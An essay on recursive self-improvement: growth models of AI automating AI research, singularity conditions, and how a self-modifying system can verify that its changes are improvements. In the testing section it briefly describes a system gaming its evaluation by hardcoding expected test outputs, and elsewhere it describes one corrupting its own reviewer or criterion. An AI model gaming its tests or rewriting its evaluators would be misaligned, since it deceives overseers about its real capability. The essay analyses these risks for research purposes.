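Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected to ignoring the human case. He argued that if civilisation had developed through millions of years of steady improvement, people would surely take that as evidence for gradual progress in AI, so the rapid rise that actually happened must count at least a little against it.

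Pope thinks progress could accelerate sharply if AIs do AI research, though he expects a smaller jump than the one culture produced. Mowshowitz replied that AIs working out how to train other AIs would closely resemble people working out how to teach other people. If the AIs matched human researchers, they could also work much faster and in many copies. Pope considers the two processes different, because humans have never been able to change the architecture of their own brains. He would rather predict the effects of AIs doing AI research from experience with AI than from human evolution.

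## Does an editable optimiser change the shape of growth, or only its speed?

We can calculate which assumptions about AIs taking over AI research would only speed up the old growth curve and which would change its shape, even though we can't calculate how fast the AIs would improve. Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives a simple model in which chip designers get faster but no cleverer. He thought this case was neither realistic nor the most interesting, but its mathematics is easy to follow.

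### Researchers who run on the chips they design

In the model, y is the total research done so far, in years of the researchers' own working time, and s is the speed of the best computers. Research makes computers faster, so s = R(y), where R is the returns curve for chip research.

Human researchers get one year of working time per calendar year, however fast their computers are. If they start with one year of research behind them, then after t calendar years they have done y = 1 + t years of research, and their computers have speed R(1 + t).

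Now suppose that the researchers are uploads, human minds copied into software, and that they run on the chips they design. On chips of speed s, they get s years of working time per calendar year. Total research therefore grows at a rate equal to the speed of the computers:

dy/dt = s = R(y)

In each case below, y starts at 1 and the first chips run the uploads at human speed, so s also starts at 1.

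With square-root returns, R(y) = √y, computer speed grows as √(1 + t) when humans do the research. When uploads do it, dy/dt = √y, which gives y = (1 + t/2)². Speed is then √y = 1 + t/2, so it grows linearly instead of as a square root.

If R(y) = y, every year of research adds the same amount of speed. Growth is then linear for humans, as 1 + t. For uploads, dy/dt = y, so y and s grow exponentially, as eᵗ.

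If R(y) = y², humans get (1 + t)². For uploads, dy/dt = y² gives y = 1/(1 − t) and s = 1/(1 − t)². Both go to infinity at t = 1, which is called a finite-time singularity.

Research adds much less speed when returns are logarithmic. If R(y) = 1 + ln y, each doubling of total research adds only 0.69 to the speed. The uploads' equation has no simple solution, but solving it numerically shows that their computers still improve roughly logarithmically.

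The table gives the speed of the computers, s, at two times.

| Returns curve R(y) | Humans, t = 0.9 | Uploads, t = 0.9 | Humans, t = 10 | Uploads, t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + ln y | 1.64 | 1.83 | 3.40 | 4.56 |
| √y | 1.38 | 1.45 | 3.32 | 6.00 |
| y | 1.90 | 2.46 | 11 | 22,026 |
| y² | 3.61 | 100 | 121 | Infinite at t = 1 |

The change to the optimiser is the same in every row. After ten years, that change has less than doubled the speed of the computers in the first two rows but has raised it 2,000-fold in the third. Running researchers on the computers they design alters the growth law, but whether the effect is noticeable depends on the returns curve.

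Yudkowsky assumed exponential returns, because computers had doubled in speed about every 18 months. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, each doubling would take the uploads half as long as the last. They would reach infinite speed after 36 months, or after 26 if they moved to faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling.

He did not expect infinite speed, and his model can include a slowdown. Suppose the uploads start in 2008, and their chip research reaches the equivalent of 2020 and then stalls for ten working years. Their chips would have doubled in speed eight times before the stall, so they would get through it in about two weeks of calendar time.

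In the comments, Yudkowsky remarked that with sublinear returns the recursive version will be slower than the original. But the uploads are ahead from the beginning with both the logarithm and the square root, which are sublinear. They gain on the humans whenever R(y) is above 1, because they are then working faster. The remark can be true if the uploads start out slower. With R(y) = ½√y, they would begin at half human speed, stay behind for eight years and lead after that.

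The remark probably comes from using one letter for two quantities. Yudkowsky describes adding recursion as rewriting y = F(t) as dy/dt = F(y), but y is the speed of the computers in the first equation and the total research in the second. One of his examples turns y = log t into dy/dt = log y. If y starts at 1, the logarithm is zero, so the researchers would never do anything. This result depends on the choice of units, so it isn't evidence about sublinear returns in general.

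### Future computers as a test of the loop

By Yudkowsky's windfall test, the uploads have a strong feedback loop. With chips from six doublings ahead, they would do research 64 times as fast in calendar time. By contrast, he guessed that future computers would barely speed up Intel's human engineers.

A commenter named Jed, who had worked at Intel, thought the effect on the engineers would be much larger. He estimated that chip design time would shrink almost in proportion to computing power, so computers from ten years ahead would make design cycles hundreds of times as fast. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process. Improving that process takes a lot of physical experiment, and he assumed, very conservatively, that better computers would not speed it up at all.

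If Jed's assumption is right, the loop is strong for chip design but weak for transistor count, which is what Moore's law describes. The test can therefore give different results for different outputs of the same company. In reply, Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on physics simulations.

Hanson objected to the word "recursive", pointing out that a loop of growth factors, each increasing the next, need not produce accelerating growth. In the square-root case, faster computers speed up the researchers, whose work makes the computers faster still, yet computer speed rises by a constant half unit a year.

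Hanson also called the model "extremely stark" because it leaves out features that even simple economic growth models include. For example, the number of uploads in Yudkowsky's model stays fixed, although cheaper computing would let them hire more colleagues. Economists have since built models in which the number of researchers can grow.

### What the exponent r means

Many recent models describe AI progress with the equation

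dA/dt = kAʳ

where A is some measure of the technology, k is a constant and r says how strongly the present level affects the rate of progress. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of kAʳ⁻¹. Each time A doubles, this rate changes by a factor of 2ʳ⁻¹, so the next doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the last.

| r | Growth of A | Each doubling takes | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2 times as long as the last | Never |
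| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.41 times as long | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | The same time | Never |
| 1.2 | Hyperbolic | 0.87 times as long | 7.7 times the first doubling |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Half as long | Twice the first doubling |

Yudkowsky's uploads fit the same equation. If R(y) = yᵖ, the chain rule gives ds/dt = p·s^(2 − 1/p), so r = 2 − 1/p. That makes r 0 for square-root returns, 1 for linear returns and 1.5 for quadratic returns. For his exponential version of Moore's law, r is 2.

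To estimate r for AI, economists start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent. The exponent β is positive and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 24 per cent, unless more researchers join.

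With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model slows down for ever. But suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that A measures how efficiently the software uses them. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then L = C·A, where C is the amount of computing power, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

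The exponent is r = 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning that the additional researchers outweigh the additional difficulty. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates. With the two values swapped, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out that this model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, since it only multiplies researchers of the same quality. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he treats it as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on becoming cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models how many research tasks AI can do and how much research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If an AI can't do an essential task, running more copies of it doesn't make it able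 to.

### Estimates for AI software

λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier. In Jones's model, if research labour and the technology both grow at steady rates, then λ/β equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of labour. A ratio above 1 means that λ is larger than β. For example, if research effort doubles every year and software efficiency doubles every nine months, the ratio is about 1.3, and progress would accelerate once AIs did all the research.

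Eth and Davidson (2025) used this kind of ratio, which they also call r, in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The ratio is above 1 exactly when Ord's exponent is, but they are different numbers. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Halving both λ and β leaves the ratio at 1.5 but lowers the exponent to 1.1. The ratio therefore shows whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply.

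Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden considered ratios from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. AI progress would slow down at the lower end of that range, even with full automation, and accelerate steeply at the upper end until it approached the limits of what software can do.

Davidson and Houlden also estimated the size of the resulting burst. They gave about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress, at recent rates, within a single year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. These estimates come from judgements fed through a simple model, but they show that a ratio above 1 need not lead to anything like infinite growth.

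*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models imply a substantial probability of ratios above 1. It also describes the data as weak and the models as misspecified. A particular worry is that AI companies have expanded their computers along with their staff, so attributing all the progress to staff overestimates what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of computers.

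Suppose software efficiency doubled 1.6 times a year while the research staff doubled once, a ratio of 1.6. If computing power for experiments doubled twice a year and counts for half of the research input, the total input doubled 1.5 times a year and the ratio falls to about 1.07. A small further error would bring it below 1.

AI could also accelerate its own progress through hardware. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, published by Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 per cent. Its estimates are about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and about 80 per cent for producing more chips. The two hardware loops are slower, since it takes years to design new chips or build a factory.

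*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several feedback loops. Progress in one field can help research in another, and higher economic output can pay for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other fields produced a singularity within six years. The small amount of automation elsewhere matters because software research no longer has to sustain the acceleration by itself.

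### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect this kind of growth. He accepts that an AI might improve itself but thinks improvements will become harder to find. He cites the finding by Bloom and colleagues that the chip industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep up the pace of Moore's law.

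Jones's model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. Chip density doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, which makes the ratio of λ to β about 5. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but each doubling of effort still came with about five doublings of density. If effort had grown in step with density, as it does when AI researchers run on the chips they design, progress would have accelerated under the model.

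Results for other technologies are less encouraging. The same calculation for the whole US economy gives a ratio of about a third, well below the threshold. We therefore need to know how strong diminishing returns are in AI research, not just that they exist. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on growth theory, argues that the results of Bloom and colleagues don't settle which growth model is right. It notes that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement.

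Thorstad also doubts that adding computing power increases intelligence at a useful rate. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought roughly linear gains in fields such as chess and weather prediction. If that pattern held, an AI whose computing power doubled every year would improve by roughly the same amount each year.

However, the same progress can be linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another, as Ord shows using chess. Chess players are rated in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points with every version improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise about tenfold each time. The loop depends on how much each gain adds to an AI's research output, which neither chess scale measures.

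Thorstad's remaining worry is that better algorithms may not help much if memory, data or experiments can't keep up. Eth and Davidson examine two such bottlenecks: training a large model from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. They believe there are possible ways around both. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Whether it would is an empirical question, and these replies show only that bottlenecks need not be decisive.

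### How many researchers can work at once

A million AI researchers might get in one another's way. Jones's exponent λ allows for some duplication, but it doesn't change with the number of researchers, so in his model a large enough team can make progress at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. Even with every engineer in the world, a robot factory could not double its productivity within ten minutes. The engineers would have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps have to come before others.

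The same applies to AI research. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, so more computers allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make any run finish sooner. A large group of AIs must also avoid repeating one another's work and combine what they find. Trammell expects AIs to coordinate better than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records. He thinks this would be a large one-off gain, but that a limit would remain.

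Better tools can raise the limit. A good simulator, for example, would let a factory test many changes in parallel. The effect on growth depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of researchers, growth explodes as in the standard model. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, growth explodes more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

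In Trammell's model, if algorithms have historically improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, automation on fixed inputs still will not produce an explosion. But if algorithms have improved faster, that no longer shows that an explosion will happen. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents mostly duplicate work.

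### Ord's theorem on generation time

In the growth models so far, improvements feed back continuously, but a laboratory has to finish a new AI system before it can use it. Ord shows that the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes, determines whether a singularity is possible.

He first shows that accelerating growth doesn't always lead to a singularity, even in continuous models. If dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. For f(A) = A·log A, the integral is infinite, so A grows as a double exponential, faster than any ordinary exponential, but stays finite at every moment. A model that makes f(A) a power of A excludes this kind of growth, because every power above 1 leads to a singularity.

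In continuous models, only a narrow range of such functions gives growth faster than exponential without a singularity. With separate steps, the range is very wide. For example, if each turn of the loop adds A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. With one turn per unit of time, A has reached only 2 when the continuous version becomes infinite. A soon becomes enormous but stays finite, because only finitely many turns fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

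A singularity therefore requires infinitely many turns in a finite time, so the turns must keep getting shorter. Ord's theorem says that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition.
- A would pass every finite level if the loop went on for ever. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

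If the generation times do not add up to a finite total, only finitely many turns can happen before any given date. If A has an upper bound, even infinitely many turns will not take it past that bound. If the total is finite and A has no upper bound, all the turns fit into a finite period, during which A passes every level.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In one, the nth turn takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2ᴬ. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth turn it has 620 digits. But the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite total, so there is no singularity. In the other example, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. These times have a finite total, so A reaches infinity in finite time.

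The examples also show how little a singularity can matter in practice. The second example has one, but the generation times add up to about 100.6 years, and after 50 years A has gained only about 70. The first has no singularity, yet A reaches its 620 digits in a little more than two years. Anyone living through both would find the first far more dramatic.

Ord relates his result to older models of researchers speeding up their own computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that this can produce a singularity even if Moore's law isn't exponential. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first and takes 1/n² as long to develop, the development times add up to a finite total, about 3.3 years if the first generation takes two years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

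Eth and Davidson had already noted in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI might continue to shorten them. That would reduce the generation time, but a singularity would require the reductions to go on for ever. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero.

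Generation times vary widely between loops. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, finding better ways of training a model takes months, and finding a better scaffold takes seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system. He expects that a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would make some gains and then stop improving.

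### From one exponential to a faster one

Ord therefore considers a different course plausible. Progress starts exponential, at the pace set by human researchers. As AI does more of the work, the generation time falls towards what machines alone would need, and growth accelerates. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability nears some ceiling and levels off.

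A small example shows the first three phases. Suppose every turn of the loop raises capability by 10 per cent and turns take six months at first, so capability grows by 21 per cent a year. Then each turn takes a tenth less time than the one before, until turns last one month. This takes 17 turns, or 50 months, and leaves capability at five times its original level. From then on, capability roughly triples every year. If the turns had kept shrinking, infinitely many would have fitted into 60 months.

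The two versions are identical for the first 50 months, so early measurements could fit a model with a singularity perfectly even though growth was about to settle at a steady rate. Ord gives a similar warning about an AI whose monthly growth goes from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent. If that pattern continued for a year, the AI would be about 310 times as capable as at the start, on whatever scale capability was measured, but no singularity would follow.

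Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an approaching singularity, unless we already know the mathematical form of the growth. An estimate of r above 1 is some evidence of an approaching singularity, but we would also need to know how r is changing and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

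The choice of measure can also mislead. Suppose we measure an AI by the average time it works before making a mistake. As its reliability on the test's tasks approaches 100 per cent, this average goes to infinity, even though the AI might still be poor at everything else. Ord notes a similar weakness in the time horizon used by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person.

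Economists don't all use "explosion" in the same sense. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Such acceleration could last for years without ever becoming an intelligence explosion. Most people who use the singular models don't expect them to hold all the way to infinity. According to Ord, they expect the model to fit part of the curve and then fail as a limit takes over.

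Faster growth could be dangerous even if its shape stayed the same. If AI progress under human researchers follows the curve A(t), and AI speeds it up to A(10t), the world gets ten years of AI progress in every calendar year. Ord warns that this alone could bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, because safety research and public institutions would not automatically speed up too.

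## How can a system know that a change to itself is an improvement?

A self-improving system needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones, though models of an intelligence explosion usually assume that each round of self-modification makes the system better. In natural selection, the environment filters the changes, since a bacterium with a worse enzyme leaves fewer descendants. A system that deliberately redesigns itself has to judge its successor before relying on it, using only its current abilities.

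Suppose an AI reviews every change to its own code, and one change makes the reviews faster but also makes them miss mistakes about leap years. Later changes with such mistakes will then pass, including changes to the review code. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, compares this to the build-up of mutations in living things. Small faults that don't affect performance are hard to detect, and they may accumulate until the system misjudges its own successors or breaks down.

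The risk grows with the number of changes. If each change has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a fatal fault that nobody notices, a system has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 changes. In his 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky argues that average scores on test problems are therefore not good enough for changes that could fail catastrophically, such as changes to the code that interprets the system's goals. Mathematical proof avoids this problem because everything that follows from true axioms is also true, so the thousandth proof is as reliable as the first.

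### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber presents his design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

1. Programmers supply an initial problem solver, which can be mediocre, and a proof searcher. They also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever they know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how much reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
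2. While the problem solver gets on with its work, the proof searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. Each of these can propose a rewrite and try to prove something about it.
3. The searcher looks for a theorem of one particular form, which states that switching to the rewrite at a given time will bring higher expected utility than leaving the present program running.
4. If it finds such a theorem in time, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

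For instance, the machine might prove that a certain rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a second to install. It only has to show which option has the higher expected utility, without calculating either value.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", in the sense that making it is worth more than leaving the present program to continue searching. The value of continuing includes any better rewrites the program might find later, so the machine doesn't get stuck with the first small gain it finds. A rewrite that brought a small gain but deleted the searcher would fail the test if further searching was worth more. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any improvement, and it depends on the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

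The search is also extremely slow. The searcher divides its time among all possible proof-generating programs, and each additional bit of length halves a program's share. Schmidhuber shows that this takes at most a constant factor longer than running the right program from the start, and that the factor doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. But if the right program is 100 bits long, the factor is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need roughly 40,000 years to reach that program's first step. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that this helps. Schmidhuber suggests adding useful theorems to the axioms to give the search a better start, but doesn't specify which ones.

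The other practical obstacle is that nobody knows how to write the axioms for most useful changes, and better theorem provers would not remove it. For example, no known theory lets anyone deduce from a network's weights and training data how good at chemistry it will be after another month of training.

Schmidhuber's defence is that humans can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, but the history of AI suggests otherwise. The inventors of the learning rule Adam published a proof that it would settle on a good solution for a certain class of problems. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues found an error in the proof and gave simple examples on which Adam fails. Engineers kept using Adam because it worked well on the networks they were training.

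### The Löbian obstacle

A proof-based system also has a logical difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Suppose a program runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving, in a formal system T, that the pressure will stay safe. It must decide whether to hand control to a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but finds proofs faster.

The old program can't work out all the successor's moves in advance, because if it could, it wouldn't need a successor. It has to reason in general terms that the successor will make a move only if T proves the move safe, and that whatever T proves safe really is safe, so the successor's moves will be safe. But the old program can't prove in T that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

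The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If T can prove the statement "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. Suppose T proves that statement, and P is false is added to T as an assumption. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove P, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system is free of contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so T proves P.

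If the old program could prove that a move is safe whenever T proves it safe, it could prove that every move is safe, including one that bursts the tank. So it has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so the program could approve a successor that uses a weaker system than T. That successor could approve one with a still weaker system, and so on. A program that started with ten levels of strength would run out after ten successors, which is a problem for a system that is supposed to keep improving.

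Benja Fallenstein found a way to avoid running out of theories by constructing an endless sequence of sound ones, each of which proves the next one consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason by strict logic, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, as any agent in the real world would have to. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, introduces a paper by Fallenstein and Nate Soares on the related problem of how an agent can reason reliably about successors far more intelligent than itself.

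An agent can also trust its successor too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. If it can prove that its successor will press the button, it can leave the job to the successor. The successor can reason in the same way, and if every later successor does too, the button never gets pressed. Yampolskiy lists this "procrastination paradox" among the obstacles to self-improvement.

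Probabilistic reasoning offers another way around the problem, because Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this with results for agents that maximise expected utility. They show that if the world responds only to what an agent does, and not to how it decides, an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an agent has no later decision-maker to trust, and no realistic agent could plan its whole life in one calculation.

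Demski and colleagues' second result is about an agent that makes one decision at a time, which can get stuck with a worse outcome because of what it expects itself to do at other times. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red now and end up with $5. The result assumes that the agent never gets stuck in this way, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable" before trying weaker assumptions. In these models, a self-modification only fixes in advance what the agent will do in certain situations, and can't make it any cleverer. The results therefore describe when an agent would keep its present design, and don't give it a way to recognise a better one.

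A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that the obstacle would matter for real AI. He suggested that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, and that one could just as well study the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky replied that researchers have to start somewhere, and that even a wrong formal model lets them say exactly what it can't do. So far, experience supports the commenter's doubt, because the obstacle affects only systems that require proof, and the self-improving programs people have since built rely on test scores.

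### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if the behaviour of some programs has a given property and that of others does not, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has that property. Solving more problems than the present version is such a property, so no self-modifying system can have a test that accepts every better successor and rejects all others.

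Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a system from judging particular successors. For example, a program can prove that a faster sorting routine always gives the same output as its current one before switching to it. It can also consider only successors written so that proofs about them are easy, and reject any that it can't decide about. It would then miss some improvements but accept no bad changes. Schmidhuber takes this view, and adds that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime. Yampolskiy uses the theorem to argue against searching through arbitrary programs, but accepts that programs designed for a specific goal can avoid the problem.

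Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program can't solve a problem but rewrites itself into one that can, then the rewriting was part of the solution, and the original program could solve the problem after all. The argument is correct if "can solve" allows unlimited time. But a program that cuts the time it needs from a century to an hour has improved in practice.

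### Testing, and how a harmful change can win

Without a proof, a system has to try out its changes and measure the results. Suppose an AI solves 50 per cent of programming tasks and proposes 20 changes to itself. One would raise its success rate to 55 per cent, and each of the other 19 would lower it to 48 per cent. The AI tests each changed version on its own random sample of 100 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score.

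With 100 tasks, a score typically differs from the true success rate by about 5 points, because √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. The good version will score 55 on average. The harmful versions will average 48, but the highest of their 19 scores will be about 57. The top-scoring version is therefore harmful about 65 per cent of the time, and it will usually look like a clear improvement.

| Tasks per version | Typical error | Chance that the winner is harmful |
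|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 65% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1% |

A precaution that takes fewer test runs is to test all 20 versions on 100 tasks, then retest only the winner on 1,000 new ones. A version with a true success rate of 48 per cent would score above 50 per cent on the retest only about one time in ten. Giving every version the same tasks also helps, because no version can then win just by getting an easier sample.

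Smaller improvements take many more tasks to detect. If every gain and loss in the example were a tenth as large, the system would need 100 times as many tasks for the same reliability. Changes to the way a system improves itself are even harder to test, because their benefit appears only in the quality of later changes.

More computing power can reduce random error, but it doesn't cure overfitting, in which a system adapts to a particular test instead of improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a system produces 1,000 versions of itself, each able to solve a random half of all programming tasks, and tests them on the same 100 tasks. The best will solve about 66. If that version always gives the same answers, it will score 66 every time it repeats the test, but about 50 on new tasks. A capable system can also find shortcuts, such as code that recognises the test inputs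 and prints the expected outputs. New, secret test tasks reveal both problems, but they become a little less independent each time the system uses the results to choose its next change.

### Judges of different quality

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 recent papers and concludes that every kind of self-improvement depends on its evaluator. It ranks evaluators from formal verifiers, such as programs that check proofs, down to a model's unaided judgement of its own work. Researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with better evaluators. Training on a model's own output works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and less well where it can't.

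In one study in the survey, nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency, style and terminology, but less reliably brought the meaning closer to the original. The models were moving the text towards what they would have written themselves. Chen and colleagues also cite an influential finding that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse when they try.

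Whatever judges the changes doesn't have to be perfect, though. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified form of reasoning, that a model which checks its own answers is guaranteed to improve if its checking errors stay within certain bounds. The same principle should apply to a system's changes to itself, although a new version of the system is much harder to check than an answer. The system can tolerate occasional mistakes if the good changes outweigh the bad ones and no mistake damages the judge.

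A judge doesn't always have to be as clever as what it judges. Yampolskiy considers testing intelligence above a system's own level an unsolved problem, but checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the factors of a large number, even if they couldn't find them. Similarly, matches between a weak chess program and its successor can establish that the successor is stronger. General ability is the hardest to judge. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, as in Yampolskiy's example, somebody has to decide how much each game matters.

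### Does a protected level always remain?

Schmidhuber presents the Gödel machine as having no unmodifiable software, but a rewrite can't change the clock or the channel through which inputs arrive. The machine can replace its utility function only with one that is better according to the old one, so the original criterion governs every later version. This restriction is deliberate, because a system that could freely change its criterion could give itself the highest score for doing nothing.

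Any self-modifier similarly needs a criterion for success, an environment in which to test changes, hardware to run on, and often physical experiments that can't be sped up. Some of these are fixed only temporarily. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a 100-year life that spends ten years building itself faster hardware because it has proved that the gain will outweigh the time spent.

Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that a fixed layer matters only if it does some of the optimising, as the human brain does. This is convincing for the laws of physics and for some criteria. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The criterion, winning under the rules of Go, stayed the same and did none of the searching. It would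 have remained useful until the program played perfectly.

A test of 500 programming tasks is a poor criterion for improvement and can severely limit a system that relies on it. Once two versions solve all 500 tasks, the test can't show which is better, so improvement stops unless someone writes harder ones. If some tasks reward the wrong thing, a stronger search will exploit them more thoroughly.

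In much of science, judging whether a change is an improvement takes a good deal of intelligence, because no simple rule can tell a promising research idea from a dull one. If the judge is an AI model that stays fixed, the system has a protected level of the kind that Yudkowsky thought an AI could do without. If the system can change the judge, it risks the same corruption as the AI programmer with the leap years. Yampolskiy cites a related worry of the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, that a system has nothing above its top-level structures to judge changes to them. Chen and colleagues found that systems rarely rewrite their own evaluators without human review, and that people still audit the results in most of the work they surveyed.

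### Chollet's argument from environment and culture

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that the environment limits intelligence much more than believers in an intelligence explosion suppose. He regards a brain as one part of a system that includes a body, a place to live, other people and their tools. He suggested that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. Most of what people can do depends on books, machines and institutions that no individual could have created, and people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things. On this view, a cleverer AI would soon reach the limits of its surroundings, which only civilisation as a whole can gradually raise.

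But brains still matter a great deal within a given environment, which is why nobody can teach science to a chimpanzee. Human IQs also cover a narrow range, since all humans have much the same kind of brain. High-IQ people differ only modestly in their achievements, but we can infer little from this about a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a chimpanzee's.

An AI also wouldn't have to build up a culture from nothing. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written, and copies of a model can share the tools they make. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, and within days it surpassed what people had learned about the game over more than two thousand years.

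Chollet also pointed out that science already improves its own tools and methods, yet seems to progress at a roughly steady rate even as the number of researchers grows. Whether that progress is steady depends on the scale used to measure it, as the figures for computer chips show. Science also differs from an AI that can rewrite its own code, because nobody has yet been able to redesign the researchers themselves.

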